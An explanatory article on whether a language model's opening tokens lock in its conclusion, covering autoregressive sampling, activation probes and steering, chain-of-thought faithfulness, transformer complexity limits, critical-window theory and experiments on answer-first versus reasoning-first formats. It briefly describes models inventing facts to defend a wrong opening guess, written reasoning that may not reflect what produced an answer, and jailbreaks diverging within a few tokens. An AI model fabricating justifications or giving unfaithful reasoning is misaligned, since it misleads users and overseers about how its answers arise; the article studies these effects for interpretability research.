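# Do a language model's first tokens fix its conclusion?

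## How a response is generated, and three meanings of "locked in"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write replies by repeating this step. They add a token, take in the longer text, and add another. This is called autoregressive generation.

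Because a model writes this way, an answer that opens with its verdict may be suspect. If the first word is "Yes", every later word has to follow it, and the explanation may be just a defence of that opening. Responses that put the reasoning first raise a related suspicion, that the network already has an answer when it starts and the written steps play no part in producing it. Both suspicions could be described as "locked in", but they are different claims about different parts of the process, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other.

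### One token at a time

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the opening "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

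A rule then picks a word. Greedy decoding takes the most likely one, here "all", so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that large models rarely use it because the output is generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the word "that" comes up in about 8 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely.

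The network adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new set of probabilities. The token in position *i* comes from P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each candidate given the prompt and everything written so far. A single token can greatly change the probabilities for the next one. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely first token, and "Darwin" then becomes the most likely second.

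Ordinary generation has no step that goes back and deletes a token, but later tokens can contradict earlier ones. A model can write, "Yes, 91 is prime. Actually 7 × 13 is 91, so it is not." Experiments are needed to measure how often models produce such reversals. Sampling also introduces chance. If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3 as the first word of its answer, about three responses in ten will open with "Yes", the less probable word, and the rest of the response has to continue from there. Sometimes a user or an experimenter writes the opening words, called a prefill, and the model continues from them.

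### Inside the network, and before the reply

A language model turns the incoming text into probabilities for the next token by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position, transforms it and passes the result on. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and 2,560 activations per position in each layer. When the network computes the next token, it can use a mechanism called attention to draw on the activations at earlier positions as well as the words themselves. Information can therefore travel forward through a response without appearing in the words, so it is meaningful to ask whether a model has an answer before it writes one.

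A single pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation, and models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of algebra problems. The problem asks what share of an imaginary population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model writes that 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 and then picks 7.2% from the list of choices. Reasoning before answering raised the model's accuracy on that set of problems from 28% to 43%. A format that puts the answer after the reasoning is called reasoning-first, and the reverse is called answer-first.

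Many models, called reasoning models, are now trained to write a long block of reasoning before they reply, so "first tokens" can mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the reply. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its Claude documentation, describes a separate block before the reply in which the model tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. A visible reply that opens with "No" may therefore follow a lot of reasoning. Readers can't inspect that reasoning directly, because the interface returns at most a summary written by a different model. Many Claude models return no reasoning text at all unless the developer asks for the summary. Outside researchers who need the full reasoning and the activations use models with downloadable weights.

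The simplest tool is forced answering, in which researchers cut off the reasoning at some point and make the model answer at once. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence, adding a phrase that introduces the final answer and reading what the model puts next. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares forced answering with an outside reader, a second language model that sees only the reasoning so far and must name the answer it points to, if any. If forced answering yields the final answer well before the outside reader can name it, the model has information about its answer that has not appeared in the text.

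A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use about the plainest kind there is. They take two-choice questions and record the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. They average these over the runs that ended in "yes", do the same for the runs that ended in "no", and subtract:

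w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question's score measures how closely its activations point in the direction w. AUROC, the standard measure of how well these scores separate the two groups, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

Researchers can also use the same direction, w, to steer the model. While the model writes, they replace its activations x with x + αw, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. If this flips answers more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction does, then w affects the answer rather than just correlating with it.

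### Three claims

Take the question whether 91 is a prime number. It is not, since 7 × 13 = 91, but it looks like one.

Lock-in through text is the claim that words already written make a conclusion more likely to stand. Suppose the network's activations hold no answer at the start, and it begins testing divisors. By an unlucky draw, it writes "7 does not divide 91". The later steps build on this error, and the response ends with "prime". The text fixed the outcome, but the reasoning still mattered a great deal, because a luckier draw at that step would have led to "not prime".

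Early internal decision is the claim that the final answer can be read from the model's internal state before the text states it. Suppose 91 = 7 × 13 appeared often in training, and the activations indicate "not prime" before the response begins. The model still writes out the divisions, finds 7 × 13 and answers "not prime". Its wording did not commit it to that answer, since it would have corrected the opening "91 is prime" if someone had supplied it. The divisions were also a real check, because they would have led the model to answer "not prime" even if the activations had indicated "prime" at the start.

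The third meaning is that the reasoning has no effect, so the answer would be the same whatever the reasoning contained. Suppose a response rambles about the history of prime numbers while the activations carry no answer, and the network works out that 7 divides 91 only at the final position, directly from the question. The rambling had no effect on the answer, but the network had not reached the answer early, and no earlier word had committed it to one.

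Real responses will often mix these. The mixture that causes the most confusion is an early answer followed by reasoning that agrees with it. This is usually called post-hoc reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues define as reasoning produced after the conclusion is already established. Such reasoning is not necessarily a fault, since a model can have the right answer at the outset and then check it by steps that could have exposed an error. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning that appears before the answer on the page did not necessarily cause it, and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

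The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) presents two diagrams in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought). In the first, the question leads to the written reasoning, which leads to the answer. In the second, a single earlier computation produces both the written reasoning and the answer. The written reasoning may then be an accurate record of that computation, although the answer does not depend on it. One should expect roughly the second arrangement on easy questions.

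The same essay describes a thought experiment about tests that tamper with a model's reasoning. A machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then starts the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and lets you choose the last word. "French" would be true but would contradict what you were just made to say, while "Italian" would be consistent but false. If faithfulness means following the written reasoning, "French" counts as the failure. That seems backwards for a system that is supposed to be honest, and it is a reason to separate the claim that reasoning has no effect from any judgement about whether a model behaved well.

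Cox and colleagues also defend post-hoc reasoning on practical grounds, because a model with limited computing time gains little by rederiving an answer it already has right. The danger is that the early answer is wrong and the model discounts reasoning that would have corrected it.

### What would count for and against each claim

A response that opens with "No" and ends with "No" is weak evidence of lock-in through text. It would look the same if the network had the answer all along, or if "No" was simply right. A more useful test is to keep the question fixed and change the words of the response, by supplying a different opening or planting a mistake in the reasoning. It is evidence for lock-in if the conclusion changes with the words, and evidence against it if the model reaches its usual conclusion as often after a wrong opening as without one. The Paris story illustrates a drawback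 of planted words. The model might never have written them itself, and it may react to them differently than to its own mistakes.

The first sign of an early internal decision to look for is a probe or a forced answer that gives the final answer before the text reveals it. This evidence is easy to misread. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined the token just before a model named one of the wrong candidates in its reasoning. On a synthetic puzzle task, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time. A probe of the same design identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, against a chance level of about 19%. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. This pattern does not always hold. In a different model, with a different task and a different kind of probe, Han and colleagues found the final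 answer easier to decode than the next candidate.

Even when a probe accurately reads information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that could read the carried digits in long additions from a model's activations. He then swapped in activations from a matched problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the sum. The swap did not produce the expected sum in any of the 64 test pairs. Evidence for an early decision is therefore stronger when altering the state that predicts the answer also changes the answer.

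Forced answers that stayed near chance until late in the reasoning would be evidence against an early decision. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because it can miss information that is present in the activations. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading a single token's activations performed near chance, while probes that pooled many tokens succeeded on the same models.

To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers can delete it, replace it with filler or corrupt it, and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues tested both removal and corruption on five small models, using a task that asks whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers, while replacing it with a flawed argument for the opposite answer changed more than half, in every model. The models usually didn't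 need the reasoning to reach their answers, but it could still change them. This supports lock-in through text and is evidence against the claim that the reasoning has no effect. To support that claim, answers would have to stay the same even when the reasoning is replaced with an argument for a different answer, not just when it is deleted.

Reasoning can also stop affecting the answer partway through a response. Scalena and colleagues found that a single sentence often takes the model from no clear answer to its final one, and that the sentences after it don't change the answer, even though many are phrased as doubts or second checks. Before that sentence, the models sometimes had some confidence in a different answer. The study included only responses in which reasoning improved the result, so it shows where the effect ends in those responses, but not how often reasoning has no effect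 at all.

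## Theoretical reasons to expect commitment, and reasons to doubt it

### The chain rule and a small example

An autoregressive model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying its next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, for a text of L tokens. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, use the rule to explain why answer-first formats are risky. The model has to choose the answer tokens when no reasoning is on the page, so the reasoning cannot inform them. (Diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel, are not bound to this order.)

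The chain rule alone doesn't make the first answer a bad one. It is an identity that holds for any distribution and any order of writing. With unlimited computing power, a model could put the answer first and lose nothing, because

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning the model might write. It would work through all of them, note where each one leads, and open with each answer in the right proportion. A real network has a single pass in which to approximate that sum. How much harm this does depends on how good the approximation is, and on how firmly the model then sticks to its first word.

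Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and must give its verdict before its explanation. It assigns probability 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No", and it keeps whichever verdict it draws to the end with probability 0.97. It then finishes with the correct answer, "not prime", with probability 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.406. The first word alone would be right 40% of the time, so the explanation raises accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

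A second model with the same first-word probabilities that reverses a wrong start 40% of the time would finish correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.628. The difference between the models is larger under greedy decoding, where both always open with "Yes". The first is then right 3% of the time and the second 40%.

Sampling also isolates the effect of the first word. All runs on the same prompt have the same activations before that word, so only the random draw determines whether a run opens with "Yes" or "No". In the first model, 97% of the "Yes" runs and 3% of the "No" runs end in "prime", and the opening causes this 94-point gap. In the second model, the gap is still 57 points.

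### What human text teaches a model to do next

The figure of 0.97 is invented, but there is a reason to expect a high figure. Training adjusts a model's next-token probabilities to fit text that people wrote, and people who state a verdict usually go on to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) point out that speakers of English and many other languages often say yes or no before they explain. They hypothesise that language models reproduce this format, and that once "Yes" is in the text, the rest must justify it to be coherent.

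Defending an opening verdict makes more sense for a person than for a model. Someone who writes "Yes, 91 is prime" has usually thought about the question first, so the opening is good evidence of what the rest of the text will argue. A model trained on such text learns to predict support after a verdict. It still predicts support when it has sampled its own "Yes" from a 60/40 split, even though no earlier thinking led to that answer.

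Human text contains reversals too, in transcripts of speech and in forum arguments, though editing removes most of them from published prose. How often a model reverses itself should therefore depend on its training data, which developers can change. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and then the right solution. A reasoning model might readily correct itself inside its reasoning block but still defend whatever conclusion it states first in its visible reply.

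Commitment also depends on how tokens are chosen. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. It could in principle drop a wrong "Yes" if every explanation that follows is improbable enough. Zhang and colleagues could not try this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search.

### What one pass can compute

A network with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation in each pass over its input. Each round handles all positions in parallel, so a longer question adds work to each round but doesn't add rounds. Attention doesn't add rounds either, because a position in layer 10 can read only what layer 9 produced up to that position. The model can extend the computation by writing a token, which carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can build on it.

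Theorists express the limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length. Each gate takes a weighted vote over its inputs. These circuits can solve many problems, such as adding up a long list of numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought point to the same limit.

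Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The ball starts under one of five cups, and the question lists several hundred swaps of two cups and asks whether the ball ends up under the first cup. Anyone can solve this by following the swaps one at a time and remembering where the ball is. A finite-state automaton works the same way, reading its input once and keeping track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as is widely conjectured, no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the cups problem for lists of every length.

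Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the limit changes as the model writes more steps before its answer. In their main construction, the model carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes, and uses attention to recover what the machine stored earlier.

| Steps written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
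|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, the class that needs very little memory |
| About n | Every finite-state automaton, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row, a logarithmic number of steps, is the relevant one for first tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, roughly the length of a short preamble. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps would help with, so an introductory sentence before the verdict is unlikely to improve it.

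These constructions show only that suitable weights exist, not that training produces them. They also use idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

If the conjecture holds, a model that must begin with its answer about the cups will get some lists wrong once the lists are long enough. In that sense, its answer is partly a guess. Zhang and colleagues conclude the same about yes/no questions that must be worked out step by step, and they expect the model to then invent facts to support its wrong guesses.

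The proofs don't establish how often the guess is wrong, and a shortcut that one pass can compute might be right nearly every time. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, while 91 is small enough for a model to have memorised. Testing whether a number is prime is also a weaker example than finding a route through one-way flights, which is outside TC⁰ under standard conjectures. For prime numbers, Zhang and colleagues show only that a test in TC⁰ would also put the problem in L, and no standard conjecture rules that out.

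The same limit applies to early internal decisions. At the end of the question the network has made only one pass, so a probe there may find its guess about the ball, but that guess can't be reliably correct on long lists. If a reasoning-first model consistently gets such lists right, its reasoning must have helped produce the answers. For questions that one pass can handle, the theory allows the answer to be present at the start.

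### Do the conjectures still stand?

These assumptions need checking against two results from October 2026. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The arguments above don't use this hypothesis, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the refutation's consequences for circuits, which are modest. OpenAI also released a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That result leaves open whether such computation fits inside TC⁰.

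In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) lists strong lower bounds against TC⁰ as a central open problem, and none of these later results provides one. The separations that the cups and flight examples need are still conjectures.

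A newer theorem avoids them. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps. Raising the budget from n steps to n^1.01 steps thus brings new problems within reach. Earlier work on how transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other gave only a coarse version, in which t⁹ steps beat t steps. Le and colleagues sharpened it by padding the inputs with blank symbols. The theorem rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. An immediate answer also falls within a budget of n steps, so some problems are beyond every immediate answer and within reach of a longer response, whatever happens to the conjectures. The theorem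 doesn't establish that the cups are among them.

### Critical windows

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) give a theory of where in a response the outcome is settled, which we can't work out from the limits on one pass. The theory applies to any model that generates its output in stages. They treat the possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong solutions. Then they imagine taking a finished text from one group, deleting its last T tokens and having the same model write a new ending. If the new text nearly always belongs to the same group, the remaining tokens had already fixed the outcome.

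Suppose a model's stories are 25% about cats, 25% about dogs and 50% about ships. If we cut off a cat story after "The pet that Maria adopted was a" and have the model finish it again, about half the new endings should be about cats and half about dogs, with hardly any about ships. If we cut it one word later, after "cat", almost all the endings will be about cats, so that one word settles the feature "cat".

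To make this exact, Li and colleagues use total variation distance, written TV, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never overlap. Let S be the small group (cat stories), B the larger group containing it (pet stories) and ε a small tolerance. Two deletion lengths matter:

- T_end is the smallest deletion that makes shortened texts from S and B nearly indistinguishable, with TV at most ε.
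- T_start is the largest deletion that leaves shortened texts from B clearly distinct from all other texts, with TV at least 1 − ε².

The main theorem is that for any deletion between T_end and T_start, the regenerated texts are close to a fresh sample from B:

TV(regenerated texts, B) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

W is the probability of everything outside B divided by the probability of B. In the story example W is 1, so with ε = 0.05 the distance is at most about 0.085. The proof has two parts. First, if the shortened texts from S and B are nearly alike, the endings the model adds cannot make them more different. Second, if a shortened text is very unlikely to have come from outside B, the model's continuation will rarely take it outside B.

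When a model regenerates the deleted part of a cat story, the result is still a cat story if the deletion was small, but it could be about any pet if the deletion was large enough. The critical window is the stretch between the largest deletion that still gives a cat story and the smallest that could give any pet story. In the prime-number example, the first word is close to being such a window for the stubborn model. Of its texts that end in "prime", 98% start with "Yes", compared with 4% of those that end in "not prime", a distance of 0.94. For the model that often reverses a wrong start, the figures are 97% and 38%, a distance of only 0.59, so its first word leaves much of the outcome open.

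Li and colleagues apply the theory to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Safe replies nearly always begin with some form of refusal, so safe and harmful replies separate within a few tokens. Training on texts that start badly and then recover would make the two groups overlap again.

In their toy model of mathematical reasoning, the window comes later. A solution is a random walk that succeeds at +A and fails at −A. Each step goes up with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. The mode becomes clear from the text after about ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²) steps. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.015, that is about 455 steps, whether the full solution takes a thousand steps or a hundred thousand. The theory requires A to be larger than this number, so the mode becomes clear before the walk reaches an answer.

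The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the distribution of texts, but its guarantee is weak. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, T_end can be larger than T_start, and then the theorem covers no deletion at all. An outcome could also emerge gradually. The general result does not put the window at the beginning, so it fits the abrupt shifts that Scalena and colleagues saw partway through reasoning just as well as it fits a decisive first word.

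The theory also describes text, not activations. If a network has a 0.99 probability of answering "No" before it writes anything, deleting the whole response and starting again will give "No" almost every time. Regeneration would not reveal a clear window for "No", even though the answer was almost certain from the start.

### Do errors compound with length?

Critics of autoregressive generation sometimes make a broader argument. Suppose each token has a small probability e of taking the text off course. The probability that a text of n tokens contains no such error is

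(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. On this account, a long response is almost certain to fail, and reasoning at length makes failure more likely.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, at the same rate everywhere, and that the model never corrects one. Suppose we drop the last assumption, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability r at each token. In a long text, the chance of being on course at any given point then settles at r/(e + r), whatever the text's length. With e = 0.001, that chance is 91% if r = 0.01 but only 9% if r = 0.0001, so this reply to the formula works only if models correct themselves often enough.

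A constant error rate is just as doubtful. Most tokens in a solution are routine, and the risk of error may be concentrated in a few of them. Li and colleagues cite a report by Phi-4's developers that a single token can sharply lower the probability of a correct answer. If 20 tokens in 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the text has an 82% chance of avoiding error. If all 1,000 carried that risk, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

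Dependence between errors can also lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one mistake in open-ended text triggers others, and they measured false claims that built on a wrong first answer. So r may be low specifically when the model has already written an answer.

The argument also leaves out the computation that extra tokens allow. On the cups problem, each written swap can introduce an error, but without the written swaps the model is left with its one-pass guess. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall with length, depending on whether the added computation outweighs the added errors. The chain rule and the complexity results don't determine the size of either effect, and the critical-window theorem doesn't determine how often a model reverses a wrong start. Those quantities have to be measured in experiments on actual models. A simple experiment is to ask the same questions twice,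 first with the answer before the reasoning and then with the answer after it.

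## Experiments that swap the order of answer and reasoning

Yu and colleagues ran this comparison on three models in January 2026. One prompt asked for a section headed "Reasoning:" and then a line headed "Answer:". The other told the model to start with "Answer:" and the number, and to put its reasoning underneath. In both versions the grade depended only on the number in the answer section.

Of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, and LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are diffusion models. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; Math500, a set of harder mathematics problems; and ReasonOrderQA, which Yu and colleagues wrote for the study.

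Each of the 1,000 problems in ReasonOrderQA has a passage of about 1,000 tokens. Most of it is filler, but a few sentences give "secret keys", such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the keys and put them into a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. The model also has to list the keys it found, so a grader can tell a failure to find the numbers from a failure to calculate with them, which ordinary word problems don't allow.

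Qwen's accuracy on ReasonOrderQA fell from 91.8% to 29.4% when it had to answer before reasoning. Yu and colleagues give the largest relative drops as 67% for Qwen and 14% for LLaDA, a diffusion model, but their detailed results show LLaDA falling from 69.0% to 57.3% on ReasonOrderQA, which is a 17% drop. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55% in both orders, while Qwen scored about 23% when it answered first. Diffusion was an advantage only when the answer came first. When the reasoning came first, Qwen scored far higher on ReasonOrderQA than LLaDA did in either order.

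### How a diffusion model postpones its answer

LLaDA starts from 256 blank positions. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, keeps the prediction with the highest probability, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. An answer line at the top can therefore stay blank while the reasoning below it is filled in.

Yu and colleagues recorded the average step at which LLaDA had filled in the whole answer, both with its usual method and when they made it fill the blanks strictly from left to right.

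| Formula | Answer complete, usual method | Answer complete, left to right | Answer-first accuracy, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | step 10.1 | step 10.0 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | step 12.8 | step 10.1 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | step 63.1 | step 11.9 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 203.1 | step 13.4 | about 1% |

LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens was about 0.99 on the easiest formula and 0.55 on the hardest, so the usual method left the hard answers until late. The model still solved only one of 109 problems on the hardest formula. On (X + Y) × Z, correct answers were complete at about step 30 on average, and the timing of wrong answers varied more. An answer may come late just because the question is hard, so these timings alone don't show that answering later improves accuracy.

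The left-to-right run is a better test because it uses the same network. LLaDA lost 11.7 percentage points from answering first under its usual method and 16.8 points when it had to generate text left to right. Being able to postpone the answer therefore reduced the loss by about 5 points. Even the larger loss is far below Qwen's 62 points. Two possible reasons are that LLaDA's network predicts all the later positions before it fixes the answer, even in a left-to-right run, and that LLaDA gains less from written reasoning.

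Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to the way it ranks tokens by confidence, but their results leave some doubt about this. LLaDA lost 15% of its accuracy in the answer-first format when it filled the blanks in random order, slightly less than the 17% it lost when it ranked tokens by confidence. It may be stable because it doesn't always generate the answer first. Ranking by confidence did give more correct answers than random order in the answer-first format, 57.3% against 51.1%.

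Dream's drop of 46% on GSM8K was between those of the other two models. Its developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model, and Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream kept some of that model's dependence on order. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a single model.

LLaDA's advantage weakens when the answer is about as easy to predict as the reasoning. On X + Y − Z, LLaDA filled in the answer early and its accuracy stopped improving after about step 20. On (X + Y) × Z, accuracy kept rising, from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end. The advantage also weakens in longer texts, which is a drawback because harder problems need more room for reasoning. With 64 blanks, LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the keys within 11 steps, but with 256 blanks this took up to 87 steps, and accuracy was lower.

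*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that even when the answer comes last in the text, diffusion models sometimes fix it before they finish the reasoning. In a controlled test on three models, delaying the answer gave higher accuracy on all three than delaying a position in the reasoning by the same amount, so delay alone does not explain the gain. The template used in that test itself encouraged early answers, which limits how far the result extends.

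### Answer fields, explanations and marks

Autoregressive models often have to answer first because other software reads their replies and requires labelled fields in a fixed order. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested several such formats on 100 difficult competition problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 17.0% when the format had only an answer field. With an added reasoning field it scored 58.7%, about the same as its 56.3% in free text.

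The other three models' scores changed little. From free text to the answer-only form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92.3% to 91.7% and GPT-4o-mini from 59.0% to 53.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 86.0% to 89.7%. These forms were only instructions in the prompt, so a model could still write out its working before filling in the form. The stable scores may therefore not mean that these models solved the problems without working. When Fan used a setting that forces the model to reply with only a function call, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

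A form can also lower accuracy when the reasoning still comes before the answer. Fan's most elaborate form asked for the known values, the approach and each step before the final answer, yet GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because filling in the form used up its limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. An experiment on order therefore has to keep the rest of the form the same. The same caution applies to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which found that a long prompt demanding the conclusion first undid the benefit of a reasoning template on a question about a car wash.

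Experiments on older models gave mixed results. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions in two ways, giving the answer first or the reasoning first. Reasoning first raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model scored 3.4 points higher when it answered first.

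Two of Xie's examples, both from Claude, show that either order can lead to a wrong answer. Asked whether Nigeria had won a Nobel Prize, Claude chose "no" when it answered first. It then mentioned Wole Soyinka's 1986 prize for literature, but kept its answer, reasoning that the prize went to him and not to the country. When it reasoned first, it chose "yes", the correct option. Asked when you should watch out for vampires, Claude chose the correct option, that vampires aren't real, when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it worked through the folklore and chose "at night".

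The two orders can also have similar accuracy but give different answers to many questions. On a set of logic questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5% answering first and 72.4% reasoning first, but its answers differed on 13% of the questions. Across all the models and question sets, the two orders gave the same answer to between 66% and 90% of questions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers even to the same prompt.

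In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on simple logic questions. A typical question is whether a green figure must be a triangle if all triangles are green. Always answering "no" would score 51%. For 22 of the models, they compared answering before explaining with explaining before answering. Fifteen of the 22 scored higher when they answered first. Llama-2-7B scored 61% in one order and 22% in the other.

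A score of 22% on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, partly because some models reasoned at length and never answered yes or no. For six of them, this voided about a fifth of the answers. Raganato and colleagues note that accuracy fell even allowing for this. The stronger models were less affected, and GPT-4 and the two largest open models in the comparison scored 2 to 6 points higher when they reasoned first.

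Answering before reasoning may help weak models. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024), Chen, Zhou and colleagues point out that a mistake in the reasoning can't spoil an answer that comes before it. They trained small models, including GPT-2, to answer and then explain. They expected this to fail on questions that need several steps, such as how long it takes to read the Bible 15 times if you read only on Wednesdays, so they also trained a component that chooses the order for each question.

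Order also affects models that act as judges. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had GPT models rate the problems in 25 sets of dialogues, from 1 for no problems to 10 for severe ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.13 when it wrote only a score, 3.26 when it wrote the score and then its reasons, and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. The reasons were similar in both orders.

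The instructions told the judge to give priority to the number of problems, which is easier when the judge has already listed them. Without these rules, the differences between formats were smaller. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave nearly the same scores in both orders, 7.69 and 7.54. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it shows that order can change a judge's scores, but not which order makes them more accurate.

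### Asking for a justification that comes later

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) found in *Post-Reasoning* that asking a model to justify its answer can raise accuracy even when the justification comes after the answer. They compared the instructions "State the final answer immediately" and "State the final answer immediately and justify your answer" on 13 models and nine sets of questions, with the models' thinking modes turned off. Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 84.62% of the 117 combinations of model and question set.

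Most of the gains were small. The average improvement of 15.57% is relative to the starting accuracy, which was often very low. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on one mathematics competition counts as a 100% improvement. On GSM8K, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.2. A few gains were large, such as Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 43.6% to 58.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

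How can text that doesn't exist yet improve an answer? Let x be the question, d the instruction, y the answer and c the justification. The model draws the answer from

P(y | x, d)

and then draws the justification from

P(c | x, d, y)

The first expression includes the instruction d, which the model reads before it answers, but not the justification c, so the justification can't affect the answer. A developer can therefore stop the model right after the answer and keep the whole gain.

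This leaves open why the instruction helps. Sin and colleagues suggest that the network prepares for the justification while it produces the answer. Later positions can read the activations at the answer's position, so computing part of the explanation early could help the network produce the rest, and the answer could draw on that computation too. Alternatively, the instruction may make the prompt resemble text in which answers are more often right, since people who have to justify an answer tend to be more careful.

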